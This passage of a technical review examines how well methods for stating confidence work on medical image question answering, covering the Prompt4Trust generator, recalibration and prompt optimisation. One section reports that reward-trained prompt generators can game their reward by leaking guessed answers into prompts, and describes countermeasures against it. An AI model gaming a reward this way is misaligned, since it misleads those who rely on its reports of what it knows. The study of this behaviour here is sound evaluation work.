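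Kriz and colleagues leave unreadable outputs out of ECE and the Brier score but count them as wrong for accuracy, so the methods' calibration is compared on slightly different questions. This difference can't explain the improvement in calibration, because even if the plain request's 194 unreadable outputs had been perfectly calibrated, its ECE would still be about 0.47. Kriz and colleagues also leave out three questions whose images were too small for the model.

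The generator's accuracy advantage over the plain request is 5.6 points on all 2,000 questions but only 1.8 points among readable answers, so about two thirds of it comes from more replies following the required format. Against the fixed instruction, the advantage shrinks from 1.7 points on all questions to 0.6 among readable answers. Readable output is useful, but there are easier ways to get it: *LiteMedCoT-VL* (Ma, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoided unreadable replies on the same test set by reading the model's scores for the letters A to D directly. It reports a 95% confidence interval of 46.6% to 50.9% for a model with 48.7% accuracy. With intervals that wide, a 0.6-point advantage is no evidence of better answers, although comparing two methods on the same questions is somewhat more precise than this interval suggests.

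Kriz and colleagues describe 45.95% as the best accuracy on the benchmark, up from the previous leader's 42.3%. That ranking depended on which models people had submitted, since two larger models in the same paper scored above 52% with the plain request. By May 2026, Ma and colleagues had measured 48.7% for Qwen3-VL-2B without training on the dataset and 64.9% after training it on explanations from a much larger model.

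### Always stating 50%

The last two columns of the table show that every method, including the generator, had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast at its own accuracy. The generator scored 0.264, compared with 0.249 for the constant forecast. Estimating that accuracy would take a few labelled questions, but always stating 50% requires no training or labels and would also have beaten the generator. With the same answers from the downstream model, it would have given a Brier score of exactly 0.25 and an ECE of 0.034 (the gap between 50% and the accuracy of 46.6%), both better than the generator's.

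That forecast would be useless for choosing which answers to check, but it shows that lowering the confidence on every question could by itself have reduced ECE from 0.517 to 0.163.

The confidence on wrong answers is weak evidence for the same reason. It fell from 96.0% with the plain request to 57.1% with the generator, but a model that always stated 50% would do better on this measure too. Kriz and colleagues also favour the generator because its confidence on wrong answers varied less than agreement did, with a standard deviation of 0.180 against 0.301. But a constant forecast would not vary at all, so low variation is not clearly a strength.

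What matters is how much higher confidence was on right answers than on wrong ones. Kriz and colleagues do not report confidence on right answers, but their other figures set limits on it. With the generator, the downstream model gave 919 right and 1,052 wrong answers in readable form. The mean squared error on the wrong ones was 0.571² + 0.180² = 0.358. Taking their share out of the total Brier score leaves a mean squared error of 0.156 on the right ones, so average confidence on right answers was at least:

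1 − √0.156 = 0.605

Average overconfidence cannot exceed ECE, so average confidence over all answers was at most 0.466 + 0.163 = 0.629. Average confidence on right answers was therefore at most 0.696.

Right answers therefore had 3 to 13 points more confidence than wrong ones, compared with at most about 1 point for the plain request by the same calculation. The generator added some discrimination, but not much on average. The limits also imply that average confidence over all answers was between 59% and 63%, while accuracy was 47%. The system was still overconfident by 12 to 16 points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of it as conservative. Kriz and colleagues do find understated confidence, but only among answers with confidence of 40% or less.

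### Answers with high confidence

The strongest evidence for discrimination is the accuracy of answers with a stated confidence of at least 85%.

| Method | Average confidence on wrong answers | Accuracy at 85% confidence or more | Accuracy, all readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 96.0% | 44.74% | 44.8% |
| Fixed instruction | 94.0% | 46.99% | 46.0% |
| Agreement | 55.6% | 50.71% | 39.2% |
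| Weighted agreement | 55.5% | 50.49% | 39.2% |
| Trained generator | 57.1% | 76.87% | 46.6% |

With the plain request, high-confidence answers were right only as often as the others, but with the generator they were right 30 percentage points more often than the average answer. Lowering confidence uniformly could not produce this improvement.

Kriz and colleagues do not say how many answers reached 85%, and a result based on 13 answers would mean little. But there must have been at least 134, or about 7% of the readable answers, because no fraction with a smaller denominator rounds to the published 76.87%. With exactly 134, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 69% to 83%, still far above 46.6%, so chance in the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain the difference.

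It is unclear how useful the result is. If the true number is close to 134, a clinic that acts only on high-confidence answers would have to send more than 90% of questions to an expert. The comparison with the plain request is also uneven. That method's confidence on wrong answers averaged 96%, so at least 73% of them must have been at 85% or above. Its high-confidence group therefore contained most of its answers, whereas the generator's may have contained only a small share. Comparing the most confident tenth of answers under each method would be fairer, and AUROC would compare the whole ranking, but Kriz and colleagues report neither.

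The paper also gives no results from repeated training runs, although reinforcement learning results can vary considerably between runs. Its "±" figures describe how much confidence varied among answers, so they cannot show whether a second generator, trained from a different random start, would do as well.

Even taken at face value, 76.87% is at least eight points below the stated confidence. Almost a quarter of the answers that a clinician would have most reason to trust were wrong. These figures do not support Kriz and colleagues' claim that their method meets the standard for clinical deployment.

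### What the comparison with the fixed instruction mixes together

Kriz and colleagues attribute the fixed instruction's poor result to its lack of information about the individual question. Their experiment cannot establish this, because the generator does more than write a new text for each question. It also learned from 5,000 labelled questions (6,000 with those used to choose the settings), while the fixed instruction used none. Thousands of trials shaped the generator's wording, whereas the fixed instruction is one sentence that nobody tuned.

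The sentence is also a weak choice. It asks the model to think step by step and to be modest, but step-by-step reasoning may make the model more confident. "Do not be over-confident" also doesn't specify how confident to be. A model that is right on fewer than half of the questions could easily respond by reporting 90% confidence instead of 95%. Telling the model that it gets about 45% of such questions right might lower its confidence much further, and would need only a small labelled sample.

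Several inexpensive baselines would separate the three differences.

| Additional baseline | Compare with | What the difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction that gives the model's usual accuracy | Original fixed instruction | Value of one number learned from labels |
| Best of many hand-written instructions, chosen on the 1,000 validation questions | Original fixed instruction | How much depends on the choice of sentence |
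| One searched prompt, scored by the same reward on the same 5,000 questions | Trained generator | Value of a new text for each question |
| Generator before training | Trained generator | Value of the training |
| Trained generator's prompts, shuffled among the questions | The same prompts on their own questions | Whether the match between prompt and question matters |
| Numerical correction of the plain request's confidence, fitted on the same labels | Trained generator | Value of changing the prompt at all |

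Shuffling the guidance prompts, so that each question receives one written for another, would be the easiest test because it needs no new training. If accuracy at high confidence stayed near 77%, a single good prompt could work as well as the individual ones. If it fell to about 47%, Kriz and colleagues' explanation would be right.

Writing a new prompt for each question does not always help. In *GPS*, Batorski and Swoboda (2025) used the same training algorithm to teach a generator to write prompts for a frozen language model, with rewards for doing the task well. They also trained a version that wrote one prompt per task. The single prompt was more accurate at deciding whether a sentence was subjective, at 70.4% against 64 to 65% for their two main per-question versions. It was worse at simplifying sentences, scoring 44.1 against 48.1 and 52.1 on a measure of simplification quality. Batorski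 and Swoboda suggest that one well-tuned prompt can be enough for simple classification, while writing tasks need finer control. Stating a confidence might resemble either kind of task, and these results are only indirect evidence about it because they concern the quality of answers.

### What a generator can know without the image

The generator never receives the image, but it can learn how hard a type of question tends to be. Ma and colleagues sorted the PMC-VQA test questions by keyword and measured the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-2B, a newer relative of the downstream model, on each type. Accuracy ranged from 28% on 25 questions that asked for a comparison to 75.5% on 151 questions about procedures, a group that also includes questions with words such as "technique" and "method". It was 54.2% on the 921 questions about the kind of imaging and 44.0% on the 334 about colours, labels and arrows.

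Suppose a forecaster knew only the type of each question and always stated the average accuracy for that type. By these figures, it would give right answers about 2.6 points more confidence than wrong ones, slightly below the 3 to 13 points calculated for the generator. The comparison is rough because the types overlap and the figures come from another model, but it suggests that recognising broad question types could explain much of a result near the lower end of that range.

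The high-confidence result might have a similar source. Accuracy was 75.5% on the 151 procedure questions and 76.87% on the generator's high-confidence group, which has at least 134 answers. A generator that learned to encourage confidence on procedure questions and doubt on all others would come close to the published figure. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and procedure questions are not easy for all small models. InternVL2-2B answered only 35.8% of them correctly. Kriz and colleagues could check by reporting which types of question reached 85%.

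Knowing which types of question are hard helps when a system receives many kinds of question. It would not help in a clinic that asks the same question about every scan, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Because the generator reads only text, it would receive the same input every time, and its output would amount to a fixed instruction, apart from random variation in sampling. PMC-VQA is a favourable test for such a generator because its questions vary greatly.

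### Whether the guidance prompts hint at answers

A generator that is rewarded when the downstream model answers correctly can increase its reward by guessing the answer itself and putting the guess in the prompt. Batorski and Swoboda found this in their generator and tried two countermeasures. In one, a separate language model read each prompt and subtracted a point from the reward if the prompt gave away the answer. In the other, they sometimes tested a prompt on different questions from the one it was written for, where a hint would be useless. Without such controls, hints did more harm as the frozen model became larger, since a small generator's guess can replace a better answer. Kriz and colleagues describe no such control, and their instruction to help another model select the correct answer could encourage hints.

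A hint would make the downstream model's answer and confidence depend partly on a guess from the question's wording, even though the system is supposed to read medical images. This would not be cheating in the ordinary sense, because the generator never sees the correct answers to the test questions.

How much a model can infer from a question's wording depends on its training. In Zhang and colleagues' tests without the images, GPT-4 got 25.7% of the questions right and Llama got 30.8%. Random guessing gives 25%, and always choosing B gives about 32%. An untrained generator would therefore have little information to put in a hint. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 100 PMC-VQA questions with a blank grey picture in place of each image. The original model got 29% right, while a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement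 learning on PMC-VQA got 48%. With the correct images, they scored 50% and 57%. The sample is small, but the rise from 29% to 48% is hard to attribute to chance, so a model can apparently learn to answer many of these questions from their text.

Other medical datasets have the same weakness. *MedQA-MM* (2026) reports that a group of open models averaged 62.6% across six sets of medical image questions with the full input, and 54.0% with the text alone. Removing cues such as differences in option length lowered accuracy by several points.

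In PMC-VQA, an option's position is also a cue to whether it is correct. Ma and colleagues report that B or C is correct for 73.5% of the training questions and 62.4% of the test questions. A generator could learn this pattern from 5,000 examples and favour B and C without any medical knowledge.

The guidance prompts could still contain hints about the answers, even though accuracy rose only slightly. If the downstream model followed a text-based guess that was right 48% of the time, its accuracy would be close to the 46.6% it reached with the generator. The printed example contains no obvious hint, but it is only one prompt, and it was shortened. A blank-image test like Zafar and colleagues' would be a better check. It would replace every test image with a grey square and ask the downstream model each question with and without its guidance prompt. If the guidance prompts raised accuracy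 without the images, they would have to be supplying information about the answers.

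## Benchmarks: fixed instructions and numerical correction

Kriz and colleagues compared their generator with one untuned sentence, so their results don't show how much a better hand-written prompt could help. A later benchmark tried several such prompts on eight models, and none consistently improved calibration. Correcting the stated confidence after the answer reduced calibration error far more. However, this correction can't improve the ranking of answers by confidence, so a trained generator might still have an advantage there.

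### Hand-written strategies

The simplest strategy is to ask for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100%. The others add to this request or change its form:

- Step-by-step reasoning adds "Think step by step", so that the model writes out its reasoning before it gives an answer and a confidence.
- Another prompt asks for "your top 3 best guesses" with a probability for each. The most probable guess counts as the answer and its probability as the confidence. Naming alternatives may make the model less sure of its first idea.
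- A penalty warning tells the model that it "will be punished" for a wrong answer given with high confidence.
- A list of phrases can replace the numbers. The model picks one, and a program converts it, for example "almost certain" to 95% and "about even" to 50%.
- A separate question can follow the answer: "How likely is the above answer to be correct?"
- A facts-first prompt has the model list relevant facts, reflect on them, and only then answer. For a chest X-ray, it might ask for the usual signs of pneumonia before asking whether the image shows them.
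- SteerConf asks the same question several times, with instructions that range from "be very cautious" to "be very confident", and combines the answers and confidences into one result. An answer that stays the same and keeps a high confidence even under the cautious wording deserves more trust than one that changes.

SteerConf needs several replies per question, so it costs more than the others, most of which need one.

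### Eight models and eight methods

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested the first six strategies, counting the plain request, but not the last two. It used eight open models from three families: Qwen3-VL with 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters, InternVL3 with 2, 8 and 38 billion, and LLaVA-NeXT with 7 and 34 billion. The 670 yes/no questions and 1,342 open questions, which the model answers in its own words, came from three collections about medical images, VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019. The other two methods measured agreement among 20 sampled answers, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

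All eight models were overconfident. Measured by agreement, their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points, and larger models were not reliably better calibrated. Accuracy rose from 56% in the smallest Qwen3-VL to 65% in the largest, but the gap stayed at about 30 points. Marking errors may explain part of the gap on open questions, where a small language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one. An expert checked 125 of these judgments, deliberately including the disputed cases, and found that the model had rejected 19 acceptable answers and accepted 6 unacceptable ones.

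The table averages the published results for the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Method | ECE, yes/no | ECE, open | AUROC, yes/no | AUROC, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.164 | 0.297 | 0.604 | 0.704 |
| Agreement, step by step | 0.198 | 0.298 | 0.632 | 0.719 |
| Plain request | 0.243 | 0.419 | 0.560 | 0.642 |
| Step by step | 0.270 | 0.406 | 0.625 | 0.654 |
| Penalty warning | 0.242 | 0.436 | 0.552 | 0.615 |
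| Three guesses | 0.289 | 0.356 | 0.501 | 0.632 |
| Phrases | 0.386 | 0.413 | 0.575 | 0.627 |
| Separate question | 0.255 | 0.796 | 0.649 | 0.573 |

Asking for three guesses gave the lowest ECE of any stated confidence on open questions, but nearly all of the improvement came from one model. InternVL3-8B's ECE fell from 0.353 to 0.140, while Qwen3-VL-8B's rose from 0.363 to 0.420. Asking for three guesses also makes little sense for a yes/no question, which has only two possible answers.

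The penalty warning was even less effective, raising ECE on open questions in all eight models, though never by more than 0.033. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same warning on four models and also found mixed effects. Average ECE fell from 0.443 to 0.425 on the medical model LLaVA-Med but rose from 0.256 to 0.286 on MedVLM-R1, another medical model.

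The 0.796 figure for the separate question probably reflects a problem with the test. With this method, InternVL3-8B had an ECE of 0.906 on open questions. In an overconfident model, that means at least nine answers in ten were counted as wrong, yet the same model got 54% of these questions right in the agreement test. The first of the two prompts doesn't ask for a bare answer, so the judging model may have marked longer replies wrong even when they contained the right answer. Even with this method excluded, the results support Byun and colleagues' conclusion that no prompting strategy consistently improves calibration.

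### Correcting the number after the answer

Recalibration leaves the prompt and the answer alone and changes only the confidence. It requires some questions with known answers, from which a program learns how often the model is right at each level of stated confidence. Platt scaling does this by fitting an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, w and b:

new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(wc + b))

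Here c is the stated confidence. The program picks the w and b that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

The ten invented answers from the start of the report can serve as an example. Of the five given with 90% confidence, 80% were right, and of the five given with 70% confidence, 40% were right. The best fit is w = 8.96 and b = −6.68:

| Stated confidence c | wc + b | New confidence |
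|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.38 | 80% |
| 0.80 | 0.49 | 62% |
| 0.70 | −0.41 | 40% |

The curve also gives a value for a confidence of 80%, which none of the ten answers had. The correction brings ECE to zero here because two parameters can match two groups perfectly, but it would fit new questions less exactly.

AUROC stays at 0.71. When w is positive the curve always rises, so an answer that had higher confidence than another before the correction still has higher confidence afterwards, and tied answers remain tied. AUROC depends only on this order. (If the model were more confident when wrong than when right, w would be negative and the order would reverse.)

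Isotonic regression replaces the S-shaped curve with steps that never fall. Suppose a model gives equal numbers of answers at 70%, 80% and 90% confidence, and 50%, 40% and 80% of them are right, respectively. The second group did worse than the first, so the method merges the two and assigns 45% to both. Merging creates ties, which can change AUROC slightly.

Byun and colleagues tested both methods by cross-validation, which splits the questions into five parts and keeps the questions used for fitting apart from those used for testing. For the same three models as before, the average ECEs were:

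| Confidence | Yes/no questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.243 | 0.419 |
| Best prompt variant | 0.242 (penalty warning) | 0.356 (three guesses) |
| Plain request with Platt scaling | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| Plain request with isotonic regression | 0.029 | 0.035 |

Based on these results, Byun and colleagues recommend recalibration as the minimum for any medical use. They object that researchers turned to complex methods, such as *Prompt4Trust* and a method based on debate between models, before anyone had properly examined the simple ones. The criticism of *Prompt4Trust* is fair, because Kriz and colleagues already had 6,000 labelled questions and could have fitted a Platt curve to the plain request with no new labels and almost no computation.

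Recalibration is limited because it needs labelled questions that resemble the ones the model will face. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, applied Platt scaling to token probabilities from eleven models on four sets of factual questions. ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.10 on one set, but only from 0.39 to 0.28 on another, and it rose slightly on the easiest set. This is probably because a single curve was used for all four sets, although accuracy differed by almost 50 points between the easiest and the hardest. A curve fitted mostly on easier questions would still leave the model overconfident on hard ones.

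### What a constant forecast would have scored

A forecast that ignores the model's stated confidence would have about as low an ECE as the recalibrated forecasts. Such a forecast could assign every test answer the accuracy measured on the labelled questions, and its ECE would then be the difference in accuracy between the two sets. Each test part has about 134 yes/no questions and 268 open ones. With samples of that size, chance alone would make the two accuracies differ by roughly 0.03 to 0.04 on average, close to Platt scaling's ECEs of 0.038 and 0.042.

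Byun and colleagues prefer adaptive calibration error, a variant of ECE whose bins all hold the same number of answers, because severely overconfident models put most of their answers in one or two ordinary bins. On this measure, Platt scaling lowered the error from 0.243 to 0.109 for yes/no questions and from 0.418 to 0.100 for open ones. The remaining error looks larger but may also be mostly due to chance. With ten bins, a test part has only about 13 yes/no answers in each, so the measured accuracy in a bin is typically off by about 0.10.

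Calibration error therefore can't show whether recalibrated confidence is better than a constant. AUROC, which is 0.5 for a constant, was 0.560 on yes/no questions and 0.642 on open ones, the same as before Platt scaling. The recalibrated confidence contains some information about which open answers are right, but very little about which yes/no answers are.

### Changing the order of the answers

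This gives defenders of trained prompts a good reply to Byun and colleagues. If a model states nearly the same confidence for everything, recalibration can do little more than replace one constant with a better one. With the plain request, for example, Kriz and colleagues' downstream model averaged 96% confidence on wrong answers, and its most confident answers were right no more often than the rest. Platt scaling would turn almost all of its confidence figures into about 45%. But a different prompt can make the model state different confidences for different questions, and so change how its answers rank by confidence.

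Changing the prompt can raise or lower AUROC. In Byun and colleagues' tests on open questions, asking for three guesses raised InternVL3-8B's AUROC from 0.614 to 0.742 but lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's from 0.702 to 0.533. In Du and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-Med's AUROC was exactly 0.500 on all three datasets when it had to give several guesses, as it would be if the model gave every answer the same confidence.

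Step-by-step reasoning had the most consistent effect. It raised AUROC in six of the eight models on yes/no questions and in six on open questions, with an average gain across all eight of close to 0.04 for both types. But it also raised ECE on yes/no questions in every model. Choosing a prompt by ECE would therefore rule it out, though it may well be a good choice if the confidence scores will be recalibrated, since recalibration can correct their average level but not their order. The gain also has to justify longer replies, which grew from about 40 tokens to 141 on open questions. Part of the AUROC gain may come from changes in the answers themselves, as reasoning can remove some errors and introduce others.

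Du and colleagues did more than reword the request. In their main method, the model answers under the penalty warning, a follow-up prompt challenges the answer, and a second language model, Llama 3 8B, assigns a new confidence based on the exchange. The method had the following effects on 1,179 closed questions.

| Model | ECE, plain request | ECE, full method | AUROC, plain request | AUROC, full method |
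|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 0.443 | 0.262 | 0.495 | 0.551 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.327 | 0.181 | 0.564 | 0.570 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.256 | 0.145 | 0.496 | 0.593 |

The ranking of the answers improved clearly on two of these models but barely on LLaVA-NeXT. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the follow-up prompt, because the second model set the final confidence in every version of the method. For MedVLM-R1, simply asking for several guesses gave a slightly higher AUROC of 0.608. The remaining errors are much larger than those Byun and colleagues reached with recalibration, although the models and questions differ.

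Keeping the answers fixed is one way to separate better confidence from better answers. In *Separating Capability from Confidence*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of judging the same answers from frozen medical models. They report that prompts asking the model to check itself helped only a little, while predictors based on its internal signals did substantially better.

Recalibration can change the order too if it has a second source of information. Byun and colleagues added one to Platt scaling:

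new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(ac + bh + d))

The new input h is a score for hallucination, meaning an answer that the image does not support. To compute it, the program samples ten answers with the original image and ten with a slightly altered copy, then compares how the meanings of the answers are spread in each set. The fitted b was never positive, so a high score lowers the confidence. Two answers with the same stated confidence can now get different corrected confidences.

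On open questions, this raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.710 to 0.771 for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 0.614 to 0.742 for InternVL3-8B and from 0.603 to 0.703 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. On yes/no questions the results were inconsistent, and a score based on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" worked better. The method requires 20 short extra answers per question, but 100 to 200 labelled examples were enough for stable results, and it made little difference which of the three datasets they came from. It also uses the image, which Kriz and colleagues' generator never receives. A trained prompt is therefore not the only way to improve how confidence ranks the answers, and comparing a trained prompt only with plain Platt scaling would be too easy a test.

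Neither study shows whether a trained prompt generator or numerical recalibration works better. Byun and colleagues tested hand-written prompts but no trained generator, and Kriz and colleagues did not include recalibration among their baselines. A developer could also combine the two by training a generator and then recalibrating the resulting confidence.

Kriz and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of adding a numerical correction to the generator. Suppose a program replaced stated confidences of 85% or above with 77% and all others with 44%, the actual accuracies of the two groups. The generator's Brier score would fall from 0.264 to 0.242 or lower, depending on how many answers are in the first group. Recalibrating the plain request would give about 0.247. The combination scores better, but possibly only slightly, and the estimate overstates its benefit because it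 uses the test answers to set the correction. The combination's main advantage would be identifying a group of answers that are right 77% of the time, which no recalibration of the plain request could do.

### How much the wording matters

Byun and colleagues used one wording for each strategy, so some of the differences between strategies may come from the exact words. Xia and colleagues measured how much stated confidence changes when only the phrasing of a prompt changes. Their robustness measure works as follows:

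1. Ask the same question with several phrasings that mean the same thing.
2. Keep only the replies whose answer matches the answer to the first phrasing.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of the confidences in those replies.
4. Average this over all questions and subtract the result from 1.

A score of 1 means that the confidence never changed. The second step matters because a different answer may deserve a different confidence.

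The first test varied the answering instruction, for example "Answer the question" versus "Provide an answer for the question", and kept the confidence request the same. Robustness was 0.986, which corresponds to an average standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. The second test used seven wordings of the confidence request. Some changed the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 100% or 0 to 10), some asked for "confidence" or "certainty" instead of "probability", and two offered a list of phrases such as "Highly Likely". Robustness fell to 0.913, an average standard deviation of about 9 points. A question for which six wordings gave 95% and the seventh gave 70% would have almost exactly this score.

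Some of the variation comes from converting phrases into numbers. "Almost Certain" counts as 95%, so a model that would otherwise state 100% appears to have changed its confidence. The figures from different numerical scales and different nouns agreed better with one another than with the phrases. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less consistent than larger ones, especially when they had to choose a phrase by its letter.

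A high average can also hide large changes on individual questions. When asked for the element with the symbol Ti, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers under all ten versions of the answering instruction. Its stated confidence was 100% with five versions and 0% with the other five, even though the confidence request was identical each time.

High robustness isn't always good, because a model that outputs 95% confidence for every question, whatever the guidance prompt, scores a perfect 1. A lower score shows that confidence changes with the prompt, but not whether it changes in the right direction. A developer choosing a hand-written prompt should therefore measure the AUROC of several wordings on labelled questions, and measure again even if only the instruction for answering changes.

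## Experiments that optimise one prompt without training a generator

Hand-written prompts have had inconsistent effects on calibration, but researchers had tried only a few wordings of each. A program can test many more and revise them based on the errors they produce. The experiments in this section add the same text to every question and don't train a generator, so they are only indirect evidence about *Prompt4Trust*, but they show how much a better prompt can achieve by itself. Brier scores fell substantially in some of them, but mostly because the downstream model answered more questions correctly.

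### Reflective Prompt Tuning

Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, automate the trial and error by which an engineer improves a prompt. The downstream model is GPT-4.1, and a second language model, the optimiser, rewrites its prompt. Neither model's weights change. The starting prompt already asks for step-by-step reasoning, an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. Each round then works as follows:

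1. GPT-4.1 answers every question in an optimisation set with the current prompt, and a program computes the task score, average confidence and Brier score.
2. A critic model compares each wrong answer with the correct one and writes up to three short diagnoses. It also assesses whether the stated confidence was appropriate.
3. A clustering method groups similar diagnoses, and only groups with more than 10% of all diagnoses go into a summary.
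4. The optimiser reads this summary together with those from earlier rounds, so that it can avoid repeating changes that didn't help, and writes the next prompt.

The loop ends when the score stops improving or the rounds run out. A program then tests every version of the prompt on a separate development set and picks the one with the best combination of task score and Brier score. Because each round covers the whole optimisation set, the method takes more computation than searches that use a few examples at a time, but it needs few labels. For HotPotQA, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used 300 questions for optimisation and 300 for selection, a tenth of what Kriz and colleagues used for their generator.

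The other two tasks were LiveBench-Math, which consists of mathematics problems, and Formula, which requires calculations from company financial data. The table gives test results with GPT-5 as the optimiser. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Task | Task score | Brier score | Brier score if only accuracy had changed | Constant forecast at final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
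| HotPotQA | 55.5% → 68.4% | 0.438 → 0.241 | 0.311 | 0.216 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.1% → 70.5% | 0.347 → 0.174 | 0.247 | 0.208 |
| Formula | 72.3% → 84.0% | 0.272 → 0.129 | 0.157 | 0.134 |

### How much of the gain is accuracy

A model that always states 100% has a Brier score equal to its error rate, since each wrong answer adds 1 and each right answer adds 0 before averaging. GPT-4.1 was close to this with the starting prompts. It got 44.5% of the HotPotQA questions wrong and had a Brier score of 0.438, the same as if it had stated about 99% every time. The equivalent constant is also about 99% for Formula, and about 90% for LiveBench-Math.

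If GPT-4.1 had kept stating those figures while its accuracy rose to the final level, its Brier scores would have fallen to the values in the fourth column. That drop is 64% of the actual improvement on HotPotQA, 58% on LiveBench-Math and 80% on Formula. Improvements in its stated confidence account for the rest.

Some of the accuracy gain on HotPotQA also came from how answers were worded. Scoring there depends on an answer's exact words, and much of the optimised prompt consists of instructions to copy the shortest matching phrase from the text, leave out words such as "about", and give only the year when the question asks for a year. If GPT-4.1 had the right fact but worded it wrongly, its high confidence was more justified than the Brier score suggests. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), which studies only accuracy, reports a similar change. A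 prompt found by search raised a DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test from 85.2% to 90.8%, and its main visible effect was that the model output only the boxed answer.

The optimised HotPotQA prompt also includes a rule that assigns a confidence of 0.85 when exactly one unambiguous phrase in the text answers the question, about 0.55 when there is minor ambiguity, about 0.35 when the support is partial, and at most 0.25 when it is weak. This matters for the argument about trained generators because a single fixed prompt can specify different confidence for different questions. Kriz and colleagues object that fixed instructions take no account of the individual question, but this objection applies much less to a rule like this than to "do not be over-confident".

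It is unclear whether GPT-4.1 applied the rule with any skill. If it had stated 85% for every HotPotQA answer, its Brier score would have been 0.244, almost the same as the published 0.241. The four levels may therefore have done little more than lower the usual confidence from 99% to 85%. Always stating 68.4% would have given a better Brier score than either.

On the other two tasks the final Brier score is lower than the constant forecast's, which requires some discrimination. The margin on Formula is 0.005 with 200 test questions, too small to mean much. The margin of 0.034 on LiveBench-Math is more convincing, although that task score is an average over four kinds of problem and may differ from accuracy on the 122 test questions. Accuracy would have to be about 78% for a constant forecast to match the final Brier score of 0.174. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report neither ECE nor AUROC,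 so it isn't possible to say more about how well the confidence ranked the answers.

### GEPA with confidence feedback, and weaker optimisers

*GEPA* (2025) introduced a related search that works with small batches of questions. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) uses it and describes the procedure. A language model reads the results from one batch, along with a numerical score and written feedback, and proposes a revised prompt. The search keeps a pool of prompts that each did best on at least one validation question, so a prompt that handles an unusual kind of question well can stay in the pool even if its average score is lower.

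Fatahi Bayat and colleagues added information about confidence and calibration to GEPA's written feedback, but the search still selected prompts mainly by task score. With GPT-5 as the optimiser, the Brier score fell from 0.410 to 0.296 on HotPotQA, from 0.543 to 0.519 on LiveBench-Math and from 0.262 to 0.246 on Formula. With the smaller GPT-5-mini, the task score on LiveBench-Math stayed at 40.1% and the Brier score at 0.543, probably because the search returned its starting prompt.

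Fatahi Bayat and colleagues suggest that the extra feedback distracted the weaker optimiser. This has some support, since GEPA without confidence feedback had raised the LiveBench-Math score from 40.6% to 46.9% with the same optimiser, but these are single runs on 122 questions. Selecting prompts by task score may also contribute, because it gives little advantage to a prompt that improves only the confidence.

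Reflective Prompt Tuning and GEPA started from different prompts, which makes their final scores hard to compare. On LiveBench-Math, before any optimisation, GPT-4.1 scored 58.1% with the starting prompt for Reflective Prompt Tuning and 40.1% with the one for GEPA. That 18-point difference is larger than any improvement in task score that either method made with confidence feedback.

Comparing each final Brier score with the error rate shows whether the model's stated confidence changed. If the two are nearly equal, the model was almost certainly still stating close to 100% confidence throughout.

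| Method and optimiser | HotPotQA error rate | HotPotQA Brier | Formula error rate | Formula Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective Prompt Tuning, GPT-5 | 0.316 | 0.241 | 0.160 | 0.129 |
| Reflective Prompt Tuning, GPT-5-mini | 0.348 | 0.309 | 0.260 | 0.256 |
| Reflective Prompt Tuning, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.342 | 0.326 | 0.260 | 0.239 |
| Reflective Prompt Tuning, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.354 | 0.346 | 0.265 | 0.262 |
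| GEPA, GPT-5 | 0.332 | 0.296 | 0.245 | 0.246 |
| GEPA, GPT-5-mini | 0.344 | 0.309 | 0.275 | 0.260 |
| GEPA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.320 | 0.306 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| GEPA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.336 | 0.325 | 0.255 | 0.255 |

Reflective Prompt Tuning with GPT-5 is the only combination that brought the Brier score well below the error rate on both tasks. With the Gemini optimisers, GPT-4.1's confidence on HotPotQA apparently stayed almost as high as before, and nearly all of the improvement came from better answers. These optimisers had the same kind of calibration feedback, so feedback isn't enough unless the optimiser turns it into an instruction that changes the model's confidence.

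Fatahi Bayat and colleagues give no Brier scores for Reflective Prompt Tuning without its calibration signals, so part of the improvement in confidence could be a by-product of instructions to check the answer.

### A record of past mistakes

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, take a different approach, which they revised in 2026. Instead of searching for good instructions, they show the downstream model a record of its own earlier mistakes. The model first plays a game of 50 rounds with four-option questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. In each round it gives an answer and a confidence c between 25% and 99%, and a program gives it a score:

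- 30 × log₂(4c) if the answer is right
- 30 × log₂(4(1 − c)/3) if the answer is wrong

A confidence of 25%, the chance of guessing correctly, scores zero whether the answer is right or wrong. At 90%, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer earns 60 and a wrong one loses 187. Like the *Prompt4Trust* reward, this is a logarithmic rule whose expected score is highest when confidence equals the chance of being right. But this experiment involves no training, and the scores affect the model only as text.

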